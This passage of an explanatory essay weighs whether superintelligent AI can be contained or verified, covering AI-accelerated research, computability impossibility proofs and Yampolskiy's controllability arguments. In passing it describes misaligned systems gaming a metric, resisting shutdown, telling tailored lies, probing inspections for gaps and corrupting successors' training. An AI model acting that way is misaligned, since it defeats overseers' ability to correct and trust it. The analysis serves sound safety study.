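# Can Superintelligent AI Be Kept Safe, and Is Building It a Gamble?

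## What superintelligence is, and what keeping it safe would mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. As far as anyone knows, no such system exists. The leading AI companies are trying to automate the research that could produce one, and some of their staff warn that people could lose control of the result.

The idea goes back to the mid-1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything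 else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later argument about AI safety concerns that condition.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most writers now use this definition. Unlike Good's, it allows a few exceptions. Both definitions concern only performance, so a machine could satisfy either one whatever its goals were, and whether or not it was conscious.

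Chess engines have beaten every human player for decades and can do nothing else, so they are superhuman but narrow. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that roughly matches humans across the whole range of cognitive work, though people use the term loosely. Superintelligence lies well beyond that. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since a company with one human-level system could run many copies of it at once.

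Some critics argue that intelligence is not a single quantity, so the comparison is confused. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that minds have many separate abilities in different mixtures, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Today's systems do have very uneven abilities. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, but OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

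But the objection does not refute Bostrom's definition, because the definition does not depend on a single scale of intelligence. A system that beats people at essentially every task is ahead however the tasks are weighted. The critics do cast doubt on the idea that a machine would become superintelligent on one particular day. A system could be far better than people at hacking, persuasion and research but still clumsy with physical objects, and it might be dangerous long before it met the definition.

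### Four meanings of "safe", on one power grid

Suppose an operator puts an AI system in charge of a national power grid and tells it to keep the lights on at the lowest cost.

A system is *aligned* if its goals and conduct fit what its developers or users intend. Suppose developers train a system that controls a power grid to minimise the outages that electricity meters record. In a cold snap, it cuts off the districts whose meters have stopped reporting, because outages there aren't counted. Recorded outages stay low while people freeze. The system is misaligned, even though its behaviour fits the training target perfectly.

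*Control* is people's ability to halt, constrain or redirect a system whatever its goals are. If the engineers notice the dark districts, and every substation has a manual switch that the system cannot override, they take back the grid and the harm lasts an hour. Control has held in this case even though alignment failed. People can also lose control of a system that remains aligned. For example, a system might do exactly what the operator wants for ten years, during which the utility lays off its dispatchers and removes the manual switches. If a bad software update then makes the system misaligned, nobody can step in.

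*Containment* means controlling a system by limiting what it can reach or affect. The engineers might keep the system off the internet and let it send nothing except output levels to power stations. This barrier could stop the system from copying itself to other computers, but the system could still cause a blackout through the output levels it is allowed to send. An uncontained system, such as one with full internet access, may still have a working off switch.

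*Assurance* is justified confidence, open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It depends on the evidence people have. The grid system could be aligned, contained and easy to switch off, but it would not be assured if the regulator had only the manufacturer's word for this. A regulator could also have good grounds to approve a system it suspects is misaligned, if the stated use is to suggest output levels that a human dispatcher approves one by one. That approval would not cover running the same system unattended.

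If a system has ordinary ability, the dispatcher can compare its plan with her own. A superintelligent system's plans would be better than hers for reasons she might not be able to follow, so she might not be able to tell a harmful plan from a brilliant one.

### The two claims

The two central claims in the dispute are that nobody can assure the safety of superintelligence, and that companies and states that build it anyway are collectively gambling with everyone's lives. The possible loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

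The claim about assurance is that nobody could have good grounds for saying beforehand that a superintelligence will be harmless, even if it turns out to be. In the strong version, no method could ever supply those grounds. In the weak version, nobody has such a method or will have one in time. A mathematical proof might settle the strong version, but whether the weak one is true depends on the state of research and how long researchers have.

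A lack of assurance that superintelligent AI can be kept safe would not by itself make building it a reckless gamble. People do many things without assurance, and whether a choice is reckless depends on the odds, the stakes and the alternatives. Someone could also think assurance is achievable and still accuse a company of gambling because it went ahead without waiting for it.

Some researchers who were once more optimistic now share these worries. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, long expected AI to advance gradually and developers to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He said this when announcing that he would join the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

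### Where systems stand in late 2026

One common measure of an AI system's ability is how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete. The Berkeley nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tracks the task length at which systems succeed half the time. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems managed tasks of a few seconds in 2023 and now manage AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. METR's measure doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend held, systems would handle projects of several months by mid-2028, but this projection extends a short trend a long way.

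Another measure is the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimates the share of research work that its systems complete with only high-level human supervision. That estimate rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

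*Recursive self-improvement* is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It is "full" when no human takes part. Some people use the term only for the full version, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* does. The full version has not begun, but recursive self-improvement in the broader sense has. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes some version of it as already operating, and adds that researchers have no agreed measure of how far the automation has gone.

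### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

The best outside evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed around 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

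This rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used for training) did not cause the change. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI help. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts that share at about 80%, also with wide uncertainty.

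Yet in the September 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a release), Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling. The two findings do not necessarily contradict each other, because they are based on overlapping but slightly different measures.

The estimates differ partly because they include different models. In its later card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got a higher number by adding models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae explains. The last of these models finished training in September or October, around the time of the Opus card or after it.

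The 1.9 figure covers acceleration from every source, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. In its much smaller contribution to the Opus 5.5 card, METR (2026) asked the narrower question of whether AI itself had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. If Anthropic's September finding was also about AI's contribution, METR's later numbers do not refute it. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is a rough estimate from uncertain inputs, but it is less than a doubling.

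An average over one year, with an interval that starts at 1.5, also does not establish a "sustained" doubling of the rate. Thezvi recalls the Opus card as estimating a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with both METR's range and no sustained doubling.

So both findings could be right. METR's is the better guide to the overall pace because it is newer and rests on more data. But METR concedes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Outsiders also cannot fully check the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

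In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agree with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but find it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has also passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his reply and a promise that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

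Some estimates of individual workers' productivity gains are much larger. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the self-reported figure for an earlier model was 4, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain at about 1.6. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred that each Anthropic researcher's output had more than doubled, because the company's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Colleagues of his disagree. Todd also points out that research needs compute as well as labour, so a gain in labour productivity brings a smaller gain in overall progress.

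### Could the loop run away?

Good took it for granted that an intelligence explosion would happen. The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues treats this as an open question, with preliminary evidence in favour. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

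They concentrate on software, because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while new chips and factories take years. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, which then produces still better AI. OpenAI has the computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses around 500,000 on a task that takes a person one working day. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. The estimate assumes AI systems that have expert ability and cost the same to run as today's.

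Numbers alone do not guarantee acceleration, since discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. The authors model the race between the two with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the quality of the software, $E$ is the amount of research labour, $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so everything depends on the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$. Above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. Below 1, progress fades.

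Ho and Whitfill estimate from the history of three subfields of AI that $r$ is between 1.2 and 1.9. With their average values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress will be ten times as fast as it is today after about a year and a half.

That result is fragile. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for $r$ extends below 1, so the data are also compatible with a loop that dies out. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the apparent gain from better ideas may have come from more compute. On the other hand, the estimates could be too low because they mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. The authors discuss all of these limitations.

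They list other possible brakes. Experiments need compute, and if testing an idea requires ever larger experiments as models grow, a software-only explosion is impossible. The evidence on that is mixed. Training data may run short in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that cheaper AI labour on tasks AI can already do eventually stops helping, unless AI also learns to do the remaining ones. Training runs also take time, currently three months or more. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that the time needed for each trip round the loop is crucial but neglected. He calculates that growth that shoots towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, though growth faster than exponential remains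 possible.

Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but are probably getting close. An explosion could bring medical cures years or decades early. It would also give society less time to adapt, and whoever held the most advanced systems could out-think the institutions that now limit their power. People would do less of the research and could lose the expertise to notice faults, and misaligned systems might corrupt the training of their successors. Chan and colleagues allow that laboratory work and supply chains might slow everything down, and that AI could speed up safety research too. They want governments to require companies to report how far they have automated their research, to develop ways of pacing it, and to prepare for the consequences before an explosion starts, because normal lawmaking would be too slow once it had begun.

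## What computability theory proves about containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to prove that no method could ever assure the safety of a superintelligence. It builds on a theorem that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, said that controlling such an AI would be "fundamentally impossible". The proof is correct, but it establishes much less than the press release claimed.

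### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Nobody knows which of the two this one does:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

The program tries 4 (which is 2 + 2), then 6 (3 + 3), then 8 (3 + 5), and stops only if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove since 1742, is that no such number exists. There are no exceptions below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but running the program cannot prove the conjecture, because the next number could always be an exception. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a version that opens a safe when this one would stop, so whether it is safe to run depends on whether the conjecture is true, which is still unknown.

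One hard case does not rule out a general method. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the program would stop on that input. Turing proved that there is no such procedure. His argument, in a modern form, starts by supposing that somebody has written one, called Halts. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program *p* and does the following:

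1. It runs Halts to find out whether *p* would stop if given its own text as input.
2. If the answer is "stops", Contrary loops forever.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if Halts outputs that it stops, and it stops if Halts outputs that it runs forever. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot do what its author claimed. The argument doesn't depend on how clever the author was, so a superintelligence could not write a correct Halts either. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* if no procedure answers every case correctly in finite time.

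In 1953 the logician Henry Rice proved that undecidability extends far beyond the halting problem. By Rice's theorem, any property of what a program computes is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't. Printing the number 7 is one such property. Given any program T, a programmer can write a second program that runs T with its output hidden and then prints 7. The second program prints 7 exactly when T stops, so a method that could always tell whether a program prints 7 would also solve the halting problem.

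Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, a checker can easily find out whether a program's description has more than 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Alfonseca and colleagues overlook this when they apply the theorem to any non-trivial property of a machine. Engineers can therefore make rules about the text, such as a ban on network commands, and have a checker enforce them.

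### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They generously assume that someone can write perfectly reliable control strategies in a precise programming language. Containment then needs two procedures. Harm(R, D) determines whether running R on D will harm humans. Control(R, D) blocks the run if it will cause harm and allows it otherwise.

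This definition of containment is much stricter than the ordinary one, which only means limiting what a system can reach. A locked room with no cables would not count, because the definition requires a containment strategy to let the machine act whenever the action would be harmless.

The proof turns a perfect harm-checker into a solution of the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by running.
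2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out HarmHumans, an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. Run the harm-checker on HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops on I.
5. T and I could have been anything, so the harm-checker solves the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

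A perfect Control procedure cannot exist either, since anyone could learn the answer by watching whether it blocked HaltHarm.

So the theorem shows only that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program would do harm. It leaves open whether somebody can prove a particular program safe. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this about halting, noting that Turing's result concerns "not every program" and leaves many programs predictable. They are less careful when they infer from Rice's theorem that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. Rice's theorem rules out a test that works on all programs, but people could still recognise a particular superintelligence by what it achieves.

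The paper extends its result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate any other program and that R's language contains HarmHumans. But the proof needs a program that actually runs T and then harms people, and a machine that could do this may never do it. A web browser can run any program written in JavaScript, but nobody concludes from this that the browser's effects on the power grid are undecidable.

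Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, come closer to real AI systems. They model an agent as a language model that repeatedly sends programs to a computer and reads the results. One agent they construct runs a harmless tool on the user's input and requests a dangerous program if the tool finishes. If the tool is sufficiently general, no procedure can tell for every input whether this agent will be safe. Limiting the question to a single known agent therefore doesn't always remove the problem. Restricting the agent to a short list of approved tools may not remove it either. If the list includes an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, the agent can pass it the dangerous program as data. However, Franco and Gershenson designed the agent to be unpredictable, and they show only that such agents exist.

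### Does it follow that nobody could control a superintelligence?

The theorem is about judging programs in advance, but the claim in the press release shifted from predicting a machine to controlling it, which is a different task. An engineer with a working off switch can stop a machine whose behaviour she could not have predicted, provided she notices the harm in time. A program can also do this by intercepting a forbidden operation when another program attempts it.

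Even judging a particular program in advance is often possible. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as specified. The code was about 8,700 lines of C, and the work took around 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The team verified this program even though C is a general-purpose language and no procedure can verify every program written in it.

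Alfonseca and colleagues give another example when they illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the tiny programs that write the most symbols before stopping. They mention about 40 candidates with five internal states whose behaviour nobody had settled. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state machines, again with a machine-checked proof. Finding busy beavers in general is still undecidable, and the behaviour of some six-state machines appears to depend on unsolved problems in number theory. Each case may take new ideas and more work than the last, but undecidability does not make any single case impossible to settle.

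Engineers can also choose to build only AIs that are proven to have the desired property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, since no general method can check every possible AI. Developers would start with a few components proven to have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which yields infinitely many proven systems.

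Their main requirement is that the system always halts. An ordinary feed-forward neural network meets it because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. If the input is $L$ bits long, a checker could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs and submit each output to a "judge", a function that approves or rejects it. For an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, that is roughly 10<sup>301</sup> cases. Their preferred method is therefore to run the judge on each output as it appears and substitute a harmless default for any output the judge rejects.

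The guarantee can fail when developers put the network in a loop, as they do to make an agent. The agent may never finish, so the judge may never get a final output to examine. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They concede that halting only makes alignment checkable and that somebody still has to write the judge. Writing it is most of the problem, because the judge would have to recognise a harmful plan even if the agent had spread it over a thousand innocent-looking steps.

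Gumbau Mezquita replies to this proposal. He agrees that a fixed, finite system can be checked, although the check may take impossibly long. But an AI that rewrites itself keeps becoming a different system, and he proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

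This conclusion rests on the same unsupported leap as the press release. The theorem rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system. An engineer might still prove that one particular system can rewrite its planner but can never alter the filter on its outputs. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses a fallback of halting the system after each change and verifying it again before it resumes. This isn't impossible, but it takes time, and a developer in a hurry may not want to wait.

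### Rejecting doubtful programs

The impossibility also depends on requiring the checker to allow every harmless program. A checker that may reject doubtful programs can be right about everything it approves. The Linux operating system loads one type of extension, called eBPF, into its core only if a verifier can prove the extension safe. The verifier rejects some safe extensions, which their developers can rewrite. Proof-carrying code requires whoever supplies a program to include a proof that it is safe, which is much easier to check than to find.

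Pérez-Acle works out what such a checker can guarantee. It needs a list of programs that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and the remaining programs can be either on or off the list. Any checker that never approves an unsafe program will also fail to approve infinitely many safe ones. He shows how to write one such safe program, which searches for proof that the checker has approved it and opens the safe if it finds any. A reliable checker can never approve this program, so the search never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is harmless. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, derives a similar limit from complexity. Any fixed verifier that makes no false approvals cannot certify compliant cases beyond some level of complexity. Hasan takes this as a reason to require a proof for each case.

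How many safe programs a cautious checker rejects depends on the programs it checks. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and reliable methods certified 98.2% of them as never performing the forbidden operation, without a mistake. A cruder rule, which refused anything that contained the operation at all, did worse as systems grew. Among small finite models, it admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

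Nobody knows whether a cautious checker could approve a useful superintelligence. A checker that rejects everything never approves a dangerous system, but nobody gets the benefits of superintelligence either, and a less careful competitor may skip the check.

### Finite machines

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states. If it runs on its own for more than $2^m$ steps, it must repeat a state, and from then on it loops forever. Whether it will ever misbehave is therefore decidable by watching it for that long.

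This helps little in practice, because 300 bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. No shortcut works for every program, either. Pérez-Acle adapts the construction behind Contrary to programs with a time limit. His program runs the checker on itself and, if the checker finishes before time is up, does the opposite of what it predicted. A checker that is never wrong must therefore take about as long on some programs as running them would. It also needs more memory than the programs it checks.

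Franco and Gershenson get a similar result for AI agents. Once they limit an agent's context, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools, its safety becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. Problems of this kind are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and most computer scientists doubt that any fast general method exists for them. The finite-machine objection is therefore right that checking safety is not strictly impossible, but the worst cases would still take more computation than anyone could carry out.

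Programs that defeat a safety checker may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one that he could classify. The programs that do defeat a checker are written for that purpose. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for a misaligned superintelligence that knew how its checker worked, since it could behave much more like those programs than like random ones.

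### Trained networks and undefined harm

Nobody designs modern AI systems to be provable, and this gives people who think containment is impossible a better reply than the theorem does. Klein's team could design seL4 with the proof in mind, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. The result has no commented modules to work through in a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification has succeeded only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. A superintelligence meant to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change would have the whole state of the world as its input.

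This is a strong argument about what engineers can do now, but it doesn't follow from undecidability, because a single pass through a network always finishes. The paper also says that a superintelligence would use a language that can express any computation, but seL4 is written in such a language too.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. The seL4 team had a specification, but none exists for "does not harm humans". Franco and Gershenson call danger partly subjective. Alice may consider a program safe if it harms Bob but spares her, and both may approve a program because neither sees that it hurts Eve. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that people have no universally accepted moral code to program in. Moral theories differ, for example, on whether a driverless car should hit a barrier and endanger its passengers if that is the only way to avoid a group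 of pedestrians.

Without a definition of harm, nobody can prove a system harmless in the full sense of the word. The 2021 theorem isn't strictly about harm either, because its HarmHumans instruction is harmful only by stipulation. Engineers can still prove narrower properties, such as that a program never writes to a certain part of memory. Together, such proofs could remove some routes to disaster, but we don't know how many would remain.

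Haider defines complete control of an AI as fully predicting its actions and having it obey safety requirements in every possible scenario. By that standard, people do not completely control most of the software they use. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that people use smartphones without any proof that an app will not set off a nuclear war. They doubt that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, but say that the question cannot be answered with computability theory. Haider recommends giving up on perfect containment and focusing on monitoring, partial verification and human oversight.

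*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys a wider range of impossibility theorems and sorts them into deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. It finds that some of the theorems are too specific to apply widely or depend on unstated assumptions. It concludes from the deductive results that 100% guarantees of security are unavailable. That is right for a method that must handle every system, but seL4 shows that engineers can sometimes get a guarantee for one system with a precise specification, subject to assumptions about the hardware and the tools. Yampolskiy's broader claim, that people could not explain, predict or verify a system more capable than themselves, needs a different kind of argument.

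## Whether people can explain, predict and verify a system more capable than themselves

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people could never fully control a superintelligence, because it would be so much more capable than they are. The halting problem plays only a supporting part. He gave a shorter version for a magazine. Together with Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, reasons roughly as follows:

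1. To control a system, people must be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify that the explanations and predictions are right.
2. People cannot fully explain the choices of a system far more capable than they are, or could not understand the full explanation.
3. They cannot predict exactly what it will do, even if they know its goals.
4. They cannot verify its behaviour with certainty.
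5. So they cannot fully control it.

The argument works only if "explain", "predict" and "verify" each keep the same meaning throughout. Premises 2 to 4 are plausible if the words mean explaining completely, predicting exactly and verifying with certainty. But control probably doesn't require anything so demanding.

### Explaining

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines *unexplainability* as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a bank's neural network uses 100 facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. A list of all 100 facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless to the applicant. The applicant could understand an explanation that named only the two most important facts, but it would be inaccurate because the other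 98 also affected the result.

He supports this with a theorem about compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the system it explains but keep everything relevant. But there are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits and only $2^N - 1$ shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without loss. Some decisions may therefore have no accurate explanation shorter than the whole calculation.

The theorem proves that incompressible strings exist, but not that any particular decision is one of them. An explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the calculation. "The bank would have approved you if you earned £3,000 more" is short and clear, and the bank can check it by running the network again with the higher figure. This explanation leaves out most of what the network did, but it may be all the applicant needs.

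Yampolskiy also maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some conjectures can't be proved. That doesn't prevent people from explaining how a system reached a decision, because anyone could in principle write down every step of a finished calculation. There may be no proof that the decision was the best one, but the system had no such proof either.

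*Incomprehensibility* is a more serious problem. Yampolskiy defines it to mean that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine might hold a trillion. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, adults give a simplified answer or a false one, and Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to face the same choice with us. It could also tailor convincing lies to each listener, so people's satisfaction with an explanation would be poor evidence that it was true.

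One of his own examples suggests a partial way around this. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. The opponent replies 11 times before the mate. If there is only one legal reply each time, a beginner can play through the proof in a minute. If there are three, the proof has $3^{11}$ = 177,147 lines, which is too many for a person to read, but a simple program that applies the rules of chess can check them all. The beginner then has to trust only the checking program. This works because chess has exact rules and an exact definition of winning, which running an economy does not.

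### Predicting

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines *unpredictability* as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction that a superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

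The proof has a gap. An engineer who isn't a good chess player can still predict a chess engine's moves by running a copy of it, provided the engine does nothing at random. But she cannot run a copy of the world to see where an AI's plan would lead, so the proof's conclusion is still plausible for most decisions that matter.

It is also a weaker conclusion than it sounds, because people who can't predict a system's actions may still be able to predict the result. Yampolskiy's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers couldn't predict its next move, only that it would try to win. Similarly, a novice playing a grandmaster can't predict his next move, but she can predict that he will beat her, and the stronger he is, the surer she can be. Yampolskiy accepts this, citing work on "Vingean uncertainty", named after the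 science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which holds that as a system gets more intelligent, people become less sure of its exact actions and surer of the final result.

The novice can make her prediction because she knows the grandmaster wants to win. But people may not know what an AI system is trying to do.

Suppose first that the system's goals are good. If a system running a power grid has the same goals as its operator, she can predict that the lights will stay on, even though she can't predict which lines it will switch. Being unable to predict those decisions does no harm. If she could predict all of them, the system would be no better at the job than she is.

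If its goals are bad, she is the grandmaster's opponent. She can predict that she will lose but not how, so she can't list the moves she needs to block. Hunt and Yampolskiy make this kind of prediction themselves when they write that a superintelligence would anticipate every way of unplugging it. Such a prediction is useful because it gives people a reason not to start the game. They could also change the game, since a grandmaster who has only a king cannot checkmate anybody. Containment similarly limits what a system can do, although a tightly contained system can't do much good either. People also don't know all the rules of the real world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation, has studied the possibility that systems could win by using options nobody had imagined, just as people in the tenth century could not have guarded against the weapons of the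 twentieth.

With a real superintelligence, people would probably be unsure about its goals. A chess novice would have the same problem watching a grandmaster who may have taken a bribe to lose. She isn't good enough to tell whether a strange move is brilliant or deliberately bad, and his skill doesn't help her predict the result, since he will probably get whichever result he wants. If there is a 90% chance that a system's goals are good, and it achieves its goals 99% of the time, the chance of a good outcome is about 89%. Raising the success rate to 99.9% brings that chance to just under 90%. No further increase in ability can take it above 90%, so almost all the uncertainty about the outcome is about the system's goals.

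Nick Bostrom once suggested that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligence from the values of whoever creates it. This assumes that the creators can give the system the values they choose, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Some predictions are possible without knowing the system's goals, but most are unwelcome. For example, a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off, so a wide range of systems would have a reason to resist shutdown.

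### Verifying

Yampolskiy describes *unverifiability* as a fundamental limit on verifying mathematical proofs, software, the behaviour of intelligent agents and all formal systems. People can become confident in a result but never certain, because a proof may contain an unnoticed error and the program that checked it may have a bug. A test can reveal that a system is unsafe, but no number of passed tests can establish that it is safe in every situation.

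This is true, but it is just as true of bridges and aircraft, so it can't explain why superintelligence in particular would be beyond control. Hunt and Yampolskiy also need to claim that probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are this high. That is a judgement about how much risk to take, and no theorem about verification supports it. A better reason for special caution is that a misaligned superintelligence might look for gaps in an inspection, which a bridge can't do because it has no goals.

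If people used another AI to do the checking, Yampolskiy argues, that controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it controlled, so it would need its own controller, and so on without end. The chess example is evidence against this as a general rule, since a program that checks a forced mate can be far simpler than the one that found it. The regress is a problem only where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it.

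### Full control and adequate control

The 2022 paper also offers a direct proof that complete control is impossible. It starts with a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop. Under what Yampolskiy calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that she probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes her to the gym because she would benefit from a workout.

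Yampolskiy argues that explicit control fails because a passenger could order the car to "Disobey!", and the car would violate an order whether it obeyed or not. Delegated control fails because the machine is in charge. The two kinds of control in between trade safety against control and guarantee neither.

The paradox proves only that no machine can carry out every order people can put into words, which no soldier could do either. "Stop" is not a paradoxical order, and people who can always stop a machine control it in the ordinary sense. Yampolskiy allows that a system with some autonomy and some human control could be "very beneficial" and present only a limited risk, yet he concludes that a controlled superintelligence cannot exist. His proof concerns complete control, so it doesn't rule out incomplete control that is good enough.

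### Supervising experts nobody can follow

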